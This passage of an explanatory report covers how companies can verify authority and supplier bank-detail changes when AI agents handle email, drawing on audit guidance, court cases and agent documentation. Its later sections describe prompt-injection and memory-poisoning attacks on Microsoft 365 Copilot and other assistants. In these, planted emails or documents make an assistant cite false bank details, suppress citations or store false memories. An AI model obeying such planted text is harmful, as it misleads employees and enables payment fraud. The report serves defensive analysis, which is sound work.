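In 20 new runs with one model, adding an independent comparison with the evidence before the official report eliminated the false blame. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, found a similar benefit from a separate check with four older models. Each model turned questions into database queries and had to refuse any that went beyond the user's role. On one of the two datasets, with no worked examples in the prompt, the F1 score for refusals was between 0.55 and 0.76 when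 a single model did everything, and between 0.82 and 0.85 when a second model checked the finished query against the policy.

Every system in that study became less reliable as policies grew longer and more complex. Klisura and colleagues also cite OrgAccess, a synthetic benchmark of organizational permissions, in which even GPT-4.1 struggled when several rules applied at once. Pasting a company's whole delegation record into the prompt therefore looks like a poor way to enforce it.

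A model trained on the organization chart can still grant unauthorized requests. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented companies with 20 roles. On one of their two datasets, the most accurate model granted about 19% of unauthorized requests. A company would presumably also have to retrain the model after each reorganization.

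Much of the checking doesn't need a language model. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark of approval decisions by turning the public handbook of the software company GitLab and parts of European data protection law into 290 rules, with explicit conditions and chains of approvers. An ordinary program then worked out the correct decisions. Marlow could use a similar program to apply its limits and leave the model to read the email and supply the facts. The program would still reach the wrong decision if the model misread the email or somebody had written the rule incorrectly.

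### Profiling the recipient's authority

The same records can describe the person who receives a request. *An LLM Agent-Based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (Miyamoto, Iimura and Michishita, 2026) uses them this way against whaling, which is phishing aimed at senior people. The framework is for academics at Japanese universities, who often control research funds and whose work is unusually public.

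Language models build a profile of each person in three steps:

1. A vulnerability profile gathers public information about the person's posts, grants, collaborators and habits.
2. Risk scenarios describe whom an attacker might impersonate, what he might want and when the person would be too busy to check.
3. A defence profile combines these with internal information, including the person's formal roles, delegated authority and usual chain of approval.

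The defence profile is used as the system prompt for another model, which reads incoming email and compares each request with what the recipient may authorize, how approvals normally reach them and what they do at that time of year. The model gives a risk score, a label such as "caution" and an explanation. The recipient then decides what to do. At Marlow, a profile of the payables manager could include her $10,000 limit, so a request that she release $180,000 would look wrong no matter who sent it.

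Miyamoto and colleagues tried the framework on two academics, one of whom was an author of the paper, using a small set of sample emails. The model marked invented messages about grant problems as suspicious and rated an emailed newspaper column as low to moderate risk. The researchers report no detection or false alarm rates and no comparison with a model that lacked the profile, so the trial can't show whether the profile helped. They collected the internal information through informal interviews, which would be hard to do across a whole company. A file that lists what someone can approve and when she is busiest would also be valuable to a thief. The researchers leave tests on real mail to future work.

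### Out-of-date records and people missing from the chart

Yang et al. and Klisura et al. told their models each user's role, but a company's records of those roles may be wrong. The University of Lethbridge's signing policy, *Contracts* (2024), lists a version from December 2019, an editorial revision in 2021 and the next update in December 2024. Many people change jobs in five years, so a record that names posts stays accurate longer than one that names people, but the agent then needs a current directory to find out who holds each post.

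A single record of delegated authority is better than several that disagree. CU Boulder's *Signature Authority Procedures* make one table the source of valid signing authority and cancel all earlier delegations. If Marlow did the same, even a genuine old email in which the finance director let a colleague approve orders would no longer show that the colleague had that authority.

Some people are hard to place even on an up-to-date chart:

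| Person | What the agent may find | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who left on Friday | A place on the chart until the next update | The personnel system |
| Manager covering for a colleague | Only her usual post | A written delegation with start and end dates |
| Contractor | A company address but no place on the chart | The contract, or the employee who supervises the work |
| Executive's assistant | A junior post and requests in a senior person's name | A written delegation, or the executive |

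An organization chart is weak evidence that a listed person still works at the company or that an email from an unlisted sender is fraudulent.

Assistants are the hardest of these cases, because writing on someone else's behalf is their job. The University of Toronto's *Delegation of Authority* requires delegations to be in writing and leaves the person who delegates responsible. With a similar rule at Marlow, the agent would know whether the chief executive's assistant can approve a payment for him or only pass on his approval. If she writes from his mailbox, the agent might still be unable to tell which of them sent the message.

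When a request passes through several people or AI agents, whoever answers it can also lose track of who wanted the information. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, an employee's question went through one AI agent to a specialist agent that could read restricted records. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked what the employee was entitled to see, but never did. When the researchers attached the employee's permissions to the request, none of 20 new runs leaked restricted information, and the employee still got an answer in all of them. An email agent could likewise apply the permissions of the person who will receive the information, even when a more senior colleague forwards the request.

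### Senders outside the organization

Ana Reyes doesn't appear in Marlow's chart or its delegation record. *ROBAC* (Zhang, Zhang and Sandhu, 2006) describes the general problem that access roles, which companies usually base on jobs inside one organization, don't extend well to rules that cover several organizations.

Marlow could ask for Tarn's chart, but a copy emailed by Reyes would be just another claim in a message, and even a genuine chart might not show who can change Tarn's bank details. A better source would be a statement that Tarn made when it signed the supply contract, naming the people who may give payment instructions. That evidence comes from the right party by the standard of section 2.03. Marlow could keep the statement in the vendor master file with Tarn's contacts and bank account details.

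## Vendor master files and past payee details

A vendor master file is the payer's record of each supplier. Marlow's entry for Tarn might contain:

| Field | Entry | Where Marlow got it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name and tax number | Tarn Castings, with its number | A tax form from Tarn |
| Address | The foundry | Supply contract |
| Payment contact | Tarn's finance office, with a phone number | Supply contract |
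| People who may give payment instructions | Two finance officers | A signed statement from Tarn |
| Bank account | The account Marlow has always paid | Supply contract, confirmed by phone |
| Payment terms | 30 days | Supply contract |

The vendor master file is usually better evidence than the mail archive, because only Marlow's staff should be able to edit it. They can also check a supplier before adding it. *Protect your vendor master file from fraudsters*, from the Washington State Auditor's Office, suggests matching the supplier's tax number with the tax authority's records, looking for a business registration and running a credit report.

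Guidance on the vendor master file restricts who may edit it. Zikmund (2026), in *Breaking Down Silos to Stop Fraud*, advises that whoever creates or edits a vendor record should never approve or release payments. *Accounts Payable (Disbursements)*, from AGA, an association of government accountants, also separates updating the file from processing invoices. IOFM's *Three Vendor Audits Every AP Team Should Be Running* cites a Facebook manager who stole nearly $5 million through gaps in vendor creation and invoice approval.

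Marlow's agent breaks this rule because it can both edit Tarn's bank details and queue the payment. Few companies would knowingly give a clerk both powers. If Marlow stopped the agent from editing bank details, a fraudster who deceived it could still get it to queue a $48,000 payment, but the money would go to the account already on file.

For a past payment, Marlow's accounting system shows which supplier it meant to pay, and its bank's records show which account the money went to. *Beware of employee fraud in the digital payment age*, from the Washington State Auditor's Office, recommends comparing the two, because a supplier's name in the accounting system doesn't show who owns the account. A dishonest employee could leave Tarn's name on a payment and enter his own account number. A past payment is also weak evidence until Tarn confirms that it received the money. If a fraudster redirected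 last month's payment and nobody has noticed, his account already looks like Tarn's established account.

### Matching the invoice

Before paying, Marlow has to find the supplier's entry in the file, normally by tax number or name. It can then do a three-way match, which compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. If Marlow ordered 400 castings at $120 each, received 400, and was billed $48,000, the three documents agree.

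The match is good evidence that Marlow owes the money. The same check would also expose the fake ServiceNow invoices from the August campaign at any company that had no such order. But it doesn't verify the bank account, because orders and delivery records don't normally include one. A fraudster could copy Tarn's genuine invoice, change only the account number, and still pass the check.

The vendor file does include an account number, so software can compare it with the one on the invoice. Continia's *Checking for Bank Account and VAT Numbers to Avoid Fraud* describes an add-on for Microsoft's Business Central accounting software that has done this since 2021. If a document shows a bank account that isn't in the system, the add-on records an error. SAP has a support article for customers who want to make the same comparison in its Ariba invoicing software. Marlow should compare the number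 with Tarn's own entry, not with every account on file, since a fraudster might already be on file as a small supplier.

### Every genuine bank change is also a mismatch

The comparison works well against a fraudster who quietly alters an invoice. It is much less useful for Reyes's message, which openly announces a new account. If Tarn really has changed banks, the new account will differ from the one on file, just as a thief's would. Among requests to change bank details, a mismatch therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

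If Marlow receives 10,000 invoices a year and 100 come with new bank details, the comparison finds all 100. Under the earlier assumption that 1% of bank changes are fraudulent, 99 of them are genuine. Marlow can use the file to find the 100 requests to examine, but needs other evidence to identify the fraudulent one.

Banks offer a similar comparison for paper checks, called positive pay. *Bank Account Fraud Prevention*, from the Government Finance Officers Association (GFOA), explains that the bank compares each check it receives with the customer's record of checks issued. This catches altered amounts. An electronic version would not protect Marlow from a fraudulent change to a payee's bank details, because Marlow itself would have issued the payment to the wrong account.

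### What should happen to the Tarn request

The agent should first put the change on hold and leave the old account in the file. *Best practices for ACH electronic payments* (Washington State Auditor's Office, 2023) lists a request to change bank details just before a large payment as a warning sign, and Tarn's open invoice fits that description. If the bill isn't due for two weeks, the hold does almost no harm. If it is due today, Marlow could pay the old account. That would defeat a fraud, but if Tarn really had closed the account, the payment would probably bounce and reach Tarn late.

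The *Banking Change Verification Form* (2024) from the Wyoming State Auditor's Office tells state agencies never to process a banking change on the basis of email alone. Staff who verify the change by phone must write down where they got the number, which cannot come from the person requesting the change. They may instead verify it face to face, and the office's *Banking Verification Form* (2026) adds that they should then ask for government photo ID when possible.

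UW System (2019), which runs Wisconsin's public universities, gives its staff a more detailed list of sources:

| Where the phone number comes from | Acceptable to UW System? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's contact details on record | Yes | Someone may have changed them recently |
| An invoice paid before the request | Yes | The earlier invoice may also have been fraudulent |
| A web search for the company | Yes | A fraudster can publish a lookalike site |
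| The invoice with the new payment details | No | The fraudster wrote it |
| The email requesting the change | No | The fraudster wrote it |

UW System also lets staff confirm a change by email if they use an address on record. That check would fail if someone had hijacked Reyes's mailbox, since hers may be the address on record. The Washington auditor's guidance on vendor files is safer here because it specifies a phone call.

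When the clerk calls, Reyes can confirm that she wrote the message, but not that she may redirect Tarn's payments, so the clerk should ask for one of the two finance officers named in the file. That officer should read out the new account number, because a busy person may just agree if the clerk reads it out and asks whether it is correct. Resourceful Finance Pro's *Security best practices your A/P staff needs to follow* suggests also asking for the last four digits of the old bank details. But many suppliers print these on their invoices, so someone who has read Reyes's mail may know them.

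An incoming call doesn't count as a call-back. The Massachusetts Office of the Comptroller's *Personally VERIFY vendor invoices and change requests before processing* warns that fraudsters can clone or spoof calls as well as texts and emails. If someone claiming to be from Tarn's finance office phones Marlow to confirm the change, the clerk should hang up and dial the number on file.

A second person should then approve the change. GFOA recommends two-party authorization for wire transfers and files of ACH payments. The second approver adds little if she sees only the email, so she needs the record of the call, including the number dialed, where that number came from and who answered.

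Marlow can also wait a few days after updating the file before making the first payment to the new account, and use that time to notify Tarn through its old contact details. Marlow should notify the finance office as well as Reyes, because a hijacker could delete a notice sent only to her. *AP Fraud Bootcamp* (Richardson, 2026) sets out a sequence in which staff make and document the call-back, update the file, pay, and then confirm that the supplier received the money. Marlow could then hold later invoices until Tarn confirms the first payment.

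Richardson's list of checks also includes the micro-entry, a tiny test deposit. Reporting the correct amount shows that the requester can see the account's transactions, but a fraudster who supplied his own account can see them too.

In the earlier arithmetic, a $15 call always exposed a fraud, but a real call can fail. For example, a dishonest member of Tarn's finance office might confirm his own bank account as Tarn's, or the phone number on file might no longer be Tarn's.

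### When the phone number changed first

Suppose that three weeks before the bank change, a message claiming to be from Tarn gave a new phone number for its finance office. It didn't mention money, so Marlow's agent saved the number. When Reyes's message arrives, a clerk calls the number on file, as the guidance requires, and an accomplice confirms the new account. Marlow now has a record of a successful call-back, which makes the fraudulent request look safer than it did before the call.

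The Washington auditor's guidance on ACH payments treats a change to both the contact and the bank account within a short time as a warning sign. Zikmund goes further and requires phone authentication for any change to a supplier's contact details, not just its bank details. A company that automates its payables could easily overlook this step, because updating a phone number looks like harmless clerical work that an agent can do.

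An ordinary vendor record may show only the current phone number. A field-level history also keeps the earlier values, with the date and source of each change and how Marlow confirmed it:

| Date | Field | Event | Source | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Phone number | First entry | Supply contract | Meeting with Tarn |
| March 2022 | Bank account | First entry | Supply contract | Call to the finance office |
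| September 1, 2026 | Phone number | Changed | Email | None |
| September 22, 2026 | Bank account | Change requested | Email | Pending |

Software could use the dates to detect that someone changed the phone number three weeks before asking to change the account. But a fraudster who learns that Marlow checks only the last 90 days can wait longer. The sources and confirmations are more useful because they let software skip any number that came from an unconfirmed email, however old, and give the clerk the 2022 number instead. If that number no longer works, the clerk can ask for the finance office through Tarn's switchboard or another contact in the contract.

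A vendor file's change history helps only if the people and programs that edit the file cannot also rewrite the history. It also doesn't help if the entry was false from the start. If a fraudster set up "Tarn" as a new supplier, even the oldest number on file for Tarn would belong to the fraudster.

The New Mexico Office of the State Auditor's *Risk Advisory Electronic Vendor Fraud* (2020) advises agencies not to post vendor change forms on their websites, so that suppliers have to contact staff to get one. Staff can then ask questions, though an impostor can request a form too.

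### Checking the name on the account

Marlow could also have a bank check the name on the new account. British banks have offered such a service, Confirmation of Payee, since 2020. The payer enters a name and account details, and the payer's bank checks with the receiving bank whether the name matches the account. The payer sees whether the result is a match, a near match or no match, and decides whether to go ahead.

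The EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area to offer a similar service, Verification of Payee, since October 9, 2025. The bank must run the check before the payer authorizes a credit transfer in euros. Businesses can opt out when they submit payments in batches, as many payables departments do. If Marlow opted out to save time, its batch payments would go through without the check.

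US companies can buy something similar. GovLoop's *4 Steps to Protect Your Vendors’ Banking* suggests checking the account name through Early Warning, a company owned by large banks, or resellers that include GIACT Systems. It still advises calling the supplier afterwards on the number already on file.

A call after a match is sensible because the name and the entitlement to Tarn's money can come apart:

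| Who holds the new account | Likely result | Is the request legitimate? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger recruited to receive the money | No match | No |
| A company that a fraudster registered under almost the same name | Match or near match | No |
| Tarn itself | Match | Yes, if the finance office approved it |
| A finance company that bought Tarn's unpaid invoices | No match | Yes, if Tarn confirms the sale |

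The service is most useful in the first row's case, but a fraudster can get around it by explaining the mismatch in advance. He might write that Tarn now collects its money through "TC Holdings" and give the details of a real company he owns by that name. If the agent enters "TC Holdings" as the payee, the bank will correctly report a match. The agent should enter the legal name from the vendor file and treat any mismatch as a reason to stop, even if the message explains it.

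### A name mismatch that nobody read

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's 2025 decision in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* involved a payment with the right name and the wrong account number. Studco, a metal fabricator in New York State, had bought steel from Olympic Steel for more than nine years. On October 1, 2018, it received an email that appeared to come from an Olympic account manager and announced a change of bank. When a Studco employee asked for the new details, a second email gave an account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia.

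Studco didn't verify the change. It sent four ACH payments totaling $558,868.71 to the account, naming "Olympic Steel Inc" as the payee. The account belonged to Lesa Taylor, who had answered a job advertisement and apparently believed she was handling money for a real estate business. Investigators never identified the criminals or recovered any of the money, and Studco had to pay Olympic again.

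A supplier record could have exposed this fraud. The emails came from Olysteel.net, while Olympic used Olysteel.com. The emails also gave phone numbers in New York State and Connecticut for a company based in northern Ohio. A proper call-back would have used a number for Olympic from earlier paperwork, because the fraudsters supplied both numbers in the emails.

Accounts of the case differ on whose email the criminals broke into. The court's opinion, as first issued, says it was Studco's, but Quimbee's case summary, *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union*, says it was Olympic's. Either way, the criminals sent their messages from a lookalike domain.

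The credit union's software detected the name mismatch and recorded a warning for each of the four payments, but nobody read the warnings until Studco's president reported the fraud on November 21. The system generated hundreds to thousands of name warnings a day, some for differences as small as a missing initial. Even at 200 a day, staff would have had to check about 7,000 warnings in those seven weeks to find the four that concerned Studco. This is another case of Axelsson's base-rate problem, which the British and EU services reduce by separating near matches from complete mismatches and showing the payer the result before the money leaves.

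Studco sued the credit union for its loss. The trial court ruled in Studco's favor because it concluded that reasonable routines for passing on information would have revealed the mismatch when the first payment arrived. *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge* (Hardy, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes this as effectively a "knew or should have known" standard.

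The appeals court rejected that standard. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a receiving bank may rely on the account number even if the name belongs to someone else, unless it actually knows about the conflict, and it has no duty to check whether the two match. The code generally leaves the loss with the company that dealt with the impostor, on the reasoning that this company could have verified the account number first. The company can still pursue the account holder, the thieves or possibly its own bank. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision on October 6, 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to review Fourth Circuit ruling* (2025).

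One practical argument for the rule is that the ACH network handles more than 33 billion transfers a year, and a person can't examine every missing initial. But the rule gives banks little legal reason to read their own warnings, since reading one could create the knowledge that makes them liable. The title of the law firm Katten's commentary on the case, *The More You Know Can Hurt You*, makes the same point.

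Marlow can't ensure that Tarn Castings receives an ACH payment just by writing Tarn's name on it. Confirming receipt would also limit any loss. Studco's four payments averaged about $140,000, so it would probably have kept most of its money if it had checked with Olympic after the first one.

### Nacha's fraud-monitoring rules

On March 20, 2026, Nacha, which writes the rules of the ACH network, began to require banks and large business users to have procedures for spotting suspicious payments. This was the first time receiving banks had a part in such monitoring (Nacha, 2026). Initially, the rule covered all payers' banks, but only those receiving banks that had received at least 10 million ACH payments in 2023. For businesses that originate payments, PB&T Bank's *NACHA Rule Changes* gives the threshold as 6 million.

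ePayResources' *Payments Industry News* reports that the second phase removed the volume thresholds on June 19. Nacha applies the monitoring duty to businesses but not consumers, so Marlow now has to monitor its own ACH payments, including any that its agent starts.

Nacha's new fraud rules cover payments that a company authorizes under "false pretenses". According to American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026*, this includes business email compromise, impersonation of a supplier, and false claims about having authority to act for someone else. This matters because a redirected payment can look regular to a bank when the customer itself ordered it, as Studco did.

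Marlow's bank might see that $48,000 is going to an account Marlow has never paid, and the receiving bank might see that a personal account with modest deposits has begun to receive large payments from manufacturers. Neither bank can see Tarn's instructions to Marlow, so neither can tell whether Tarn approved the change.

A bank that suspects fraud may stop processing the payment, consult the payer, or ask the receiving bank to return or freeze the money. Consulting the payer helps only if the payer has better evidence than the bank. If Marlow's bank asks about the new account and Marlow's agent replies that Tarn announced the change by email, the agent is only repeating the fraudster's claim. The reply should come from a person who has seen the record of the call-back.

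The rules also don't require a name check on every payment. They require procedures "reasonably intended" to identify fraud, which each bank designs according to its risks. They don't replace the law the court applied in *Studco*, though a bank that investigates more payments may more often gain actual knowledge of a mismatch. It's too early to judge whether the rules reduce losses. The FBI's most recent annual figures cover 2025, before the rules took effect.

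### Two agents in Business Central

Some companies already use agents that combine email with supplier or customer records. Microsoft sells two in Business Central, its accounting and operations software for smaller companies:

| | Payables Agent | Sales Order Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it handles | Invoices that arrive as PDF attachments | Customers' requests for quotes and orders |
| How it identifies the other company | Details on the invoice | The sender's email address |
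| What happens without a match | It stops and asks a supervisor | It excludes existing quotes and orders, and may ask a person to step in |
| What a person must approve | New vendors, and turning a draft into a purchase invoice | Every outgoing message |

According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the first agent finds a supplier by looking for an exact match on the company's VAT number or Global Location Number (an international business identifier) and by comparing names and addresses. If exact matching fails, an AI search goes through the vendor list and past transactions. Microsoft doesn't mention the sender's email address as part of this process.

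A stranger could therefore put Tarn's VAT number on an invoice, and the agent would probably attribute the invoice to Tarn. The risk is smaller if Marlow pays the account in its vendor file, because a new account number on the invoice would have no effect until someone copied it into the file. The most likely loss would then be an unnecessary payment to Tarn.

Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* recommends a mailbox that vendors can't write to directly, so that employees see each invoice before they forward it to the agent. Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent* also describes an option to require a person to review incoming emails.

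The agent would leave Reyes's message for a person if it came without an attachment. According to *The Payables Agent in Business Central*, a guide from 4Sight, a company that works with Microsoft's software, the agent doesn't read the body of an email. If Reyes attached the invoice, the agent might therefore draft it and miss her announcement. That keeps the announcement from influencing the agent, but also prevents the agent from warning anyone about it.

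Microsoft's documentation doesn't describe any comparison between the bank account on an invoice and the one on file. The overview lists anomaly detection, approval flows and purchase order matching as features the agent lacks. Microsoft's *What's new and planned for Dynamics 365 Business Central*, which covers April to September 2026, doesn't include a payee comparison either. A company that wants this check needs an add-on such as Continia's or a person to do it.

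It is less clear whether the agent can match invoices to purchase orders. The overview still lists order matching as unsupported, but it may be out of date. Microsoft planned a public preview for January 2026, and Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent* reports that version 27.3 added three-way matching. Order matching makes little difference when bank details change, because an invoice with a false account number can still match a genuine order.

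The risk is greatest when the agent finds no matching vendor. A supervisor can then tell it to create one, and it fills in as many fields as it can from the invoice. It leaves the new vendor blocked, so nobody can process the vendor's invoices until a person removes the block. Microsoft notes that companies usually approve new vendors and their accounts by calling the vendor's finance department, and that the agent doesn't make this call.

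However, if the agent copied the phone number in the new entry from a fraudulent invoice, a clerk who calls "the number on file" will reach the fraudster, even without a two-stage fraud. The software could prevent this by marking which fields came from the invoice and excluding them from call-backs.

According to the FAQ, a person must approve new vendors and finished drafts. But according to the overview, Microsoft intends to make some steps in the process optional over time, depending on how a company configures the agent. Microsoft tested the agent on hundreds of invoice scenarios and on malicious invoices, but the FAQ doesn't include the results, so a company can't tell from it how often the agent picks the wrong vendor.

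The Sales Order Agent relies more directly on the sender. Microsoft's *Sales Order Agent overview* describes how the agent searches for the sender's email address in registered contacts, quotes and orders. If the search identifies a customer, the agent can use only that customer's quotes and orders. Someone who hijacks a mailbox at one customer could ask about that customer's business but could not get another customer's documents. This is a good example of using a record to limit what a request can reach, but it doesn't show what the individual sender may do, and an apprentice would seem to get the same access as a purchasing director at the same customer.

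A hijacker could also commit fraud without involving a bank account, by ordering goods in a real customer's name and having them sent to his own warehouse. Microsoft's *FAQ for Sales Order Agent* lists custom delivery addresses among the situations Microsoft tested. Like a new bank account, the hijacker's address would differ from the one on file, but so would the new address of a customer who had really moved. People review every message the agent sends and make the decision.

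Companies can choose separate review settings for incoming messages from registered and unregistered senders. The default in Microsoft's *Set up Sales Order Agent* is to review all messages from both. Relaxing the setting for registered senders would save time on familiar customers but remove a check on hijacked accounts.

The agent can't create contacts or customers. When it doesn't recognize an address, it shows the reviewer a notice, which the reviewer can clear by registering a new contact or updating an existing customer's contact details. Updating a customer's details needs particular care because a fraudster might write from an unfamiliar address and claim to work for that customer. If a helpful employee added the address to the customer's record, the agent would identify the fraudster as the customer and could use the customer's quotes and orders to answer him. The employee should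 first call the customer on a number that was in the record before the email arrived.

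## How stored context can be corrupted or stolen

When an employee adds a fraudster's address to a customer's record, the fraudster has in effect altered a source the agent trusts, without breaking into anything. Other attackers want to read the records to learn whom to impersonate and which payment to redirect.

Corrupting stored context and stealing it require different kinds of access. Anyone can add a message to Marlow's mailbox by sending one, but a stranger can't normally read what is already there. Someone who has stolen a copy of the vendor file knows where Tarn banks but can't change the account on record. An AI assistant weakens this separation because it handles outsiders' messages and private records together.

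### A mailbox that anyone can write to

In August 2024, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, showed that an outsider's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot give false information. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails, chats and files. The attack, described in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* (Lazzaro, 2024), needed no compromised account. The attacker emailed an employee and presented his own bank details as those of a company the employee trusted. If the employee later asked Copilot for that company's bank details, Copilot could find the email and give the attacker's details instead.

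The email contained a false account number and, according to the slides for the Black Hat talk *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, injected instructions about which source Copilot should use and how to cite it. Copilot put search results into the same prompt as everything else and did not distinguish external messages from internal ones. Willison's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* describes a video in which Copilot displays the attacker's information beside a reference to the wrong document. An employee who glanced at the reference might have concluded that the answer came from a company file.

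Microsoft said at the time that it was working with Bargury on the problems, but Lazzaro doesn't report a fix for this one. The demonstration is two years old, and Microsoft has since blocked many attacks of this kind, but outsiders' text could still steer Copilot in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported on EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker reach a company's internal data by sending one email that nobody had to click. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a flaw found later that year, which let a shared document make Copilot search the reader's mail and send out what it found. Microsoft fixed both flaws. In 2026, the researcher retried another attack on the consumer version of Copilot, which consistently blocked his document.

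So the conditions that allowed these tricks remain even after the tricks stop working. The same researcher argues that prompt injection has no deterministic fix and that vendors should instead limit what an assistant can do.

A fraudster might not need injected instructions if the agent searches the wrong record. Suppose Tarn's real bank account appears in the supply contract and the vendor file but in no email. A stranger emails Marlow an account number for Tarn. If a clerk asks the agent where Tarn banks and the agent searches only the mail archive, the stranger's message will be the best match, and perhaps the only one.

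### False documents on a shared drive

Company files are harder for outsiders to reach, but many employees can add to them. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, tested what a dishonest employee could do to Microsoft 365 Copilot by sharing a false document. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and adds their text to the model's prompt. In their example, a saleswoman writes a false report of falling sales to mislead an executive, while her manager's genuine report shows growth. The executive asks Copilot how sales are going:

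| What the false report contained | Copilot's answer |
|---|---|
| False figures only | Both reports, with links to each |
| A claim to override other documents | The false report only, with a link |
| The same claim and a request not to be cited | The false figures, without a link |
| A confidentiality notice as well | A refusal to answer |

False figures alone failed because the executive could see that the reports disagreed. The attack worked when the document also influenced how Copilot treated its sources. The saleswoman needed permission to share a file with the executive, but not permission to edit the manager's report.

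False documents took time to affect Copilot's answers, because Copilot searches an index that it updates periodically. With one false document and 100 genuine ones on the topic, answers changed after 74 seconds. With 50 false and 500 genuine, they changed after almost seven minutes. Copilot also kept using a false document for about 42 seconds after it was deleted, and anyone checking an answer given in that time would be unable to find its source.

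The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Microsoft contacted the researchers after they presented the work, and that the researchers considered the attack possible on RAG systems generally. Their paper suggests defences but reports no fix. David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro told The Stack that a RAG system is "a significant risk" if any internal user can change its documents.

This undermines some of the protection that a delegation-of-authority record seems to offer. Perhaps only Marlow's board can change the official approval limits. But if the agent finds those limits by searching a shared drive, anyone who can save a file there can add a rival version. An attacker who has hijacked a junior employee's account could share "Approval limits, revised October 2026" without touching the official record.

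### Memories that outlast the message

Many assistants also keep their own notes, called memory, so that they can use facts and preferences from earlier sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on memory, describes the usual cycle, in which the system updates its memory when a session ends and retrieves relevant parts before the next one. If an attacker's text influences the update, it can affect later sessions in which the original text no longer appears.

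At Marlow, an email in March might cause the agent to remember that "Marlow accepts bank changes from Ana Reyes by email". The fraudulent request could arrive in June. A filter that examined the June email would not flag it, because the harmful text would already be in the agent's memory.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each stage of such an attack. The attacker could supply only a document, web page, email or similar material, and couldn't see the memory or take part in the later conversation. The researchers counted how often a model stored the false memory, how often software retrieved it for a later task on a related subject, and how often the model then acted on it. These are the results for memories meant to change an agent's actions:

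| Model | Stored | Retrieved for a related task | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The models differ most at the first stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored a false memory of this kind, but it acted on most of those it was later given. An email agent is therefore much safer if it doesn't store the claim than if it has to recognize it as false months later.

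These rates also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers gave it documents and memory tools in the style of other companies' assistants. When a separate program managed memory, the whole attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of tests on related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of tests on unrelated tasks. Defensive instructions helped some models much more than others.

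The weakness extends beyond laboratory set-ups to real products. Pulipaka and colleagues took 25 attacks that had already worked and tried them by hand on public web versions of the assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. Because the researchers chose successful attacks, these figures don't measure how often a new one would work. The paper doesn't report a fix.

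Embrace The Red describes similar attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A document that a user uploaded could add false memories or delete true ones. In one version, Copilot stored an instruction that later caused it to leak passwords the user mentioned. Microsoft reported these problems as fixed in December 2025. Users saw a small "Memory updated" notice when a memory changed. But according to Microsoft's documentation as of April 2026, memory changes did not appear in the company's audit logs, so Marlow's security staff would struggle to find out when a false memory was added.

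Ordinary companies have also tried to influence assistants' memories. In 2026, Microsoft reported finding 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies during 60 days of examining AI-related links in email traffic. Many were behind buttons offering to summarize a web page. Clicking one opened an assistant with a prompt that asked for the summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves, in fields including finance and health. Free tools generate such links, so a supplier could try this without technical skill.

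The attempts didn't always work. Microsoft says the effect varied by assistant and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviors reported earlier, but it doesn't give a success rate. Still, remembering a sender as a "trusted source" is particularly risky for an email agent, because the agent might apply that trust to a request for money.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that one earlier attack on memory required an agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. The attack that Pulipaka and colleagues tested needed only one document. A more lasting problem is that agents that readily store and retrieve memories perform better on long tasks but also give attackers more opportunities, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026).

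### How an agent turns a claim into a record

An outsider's claim can become an internal record even if nobody injects an instruction. Suppose Reyes's email announces the new account and Marlow's agent produces a daily summary for the finance team:

| Step | What Marlow's files now contain | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | "We have changed banks" | An outside sender |
| The agent summarizes the day's mail | "Tarn has changed banks" | Marlow's agent |
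| A clerk copies the line into the supplier notes | "Tarn has changed banks" | A Marlow employee |
| The agent prepares to answer a question about Tarn | All of the above | One email and two internal documents |

The problem starts in the second step, when the summary leaves out "according to the sender". By the last step, the agent seems to have support from three places, but all of it comes from one email. The copies add no weight, for the same reason that the second bloodstain added almost none in the criminal case.

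RoyChowdhury and colleagues call a version of this a cascading attack. A user asks Copilot a question, receives false information from a planted document, and saves the answer in a new document. Copilot can then use the new document as a source for someone else. If the attacker deletes the original, the oldest surviving copy of the false information is in a document that an innocent employee created. The researchers successfully combined two of their attacks this way but don't report how often it would happen in normal work.

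An agent's replies can create the same problem. If the agent answers Reyes's email with "Thank you, we have noted the new account", that sentence is now in Marlow's sent mail, and the fraudster can quote it to a clerk. The quote is stronger evidence than the fabricated "forwarded" invoice that Microsoft found beneath executives' signatures, because a clerk who searches Marlow's archive would find the original.

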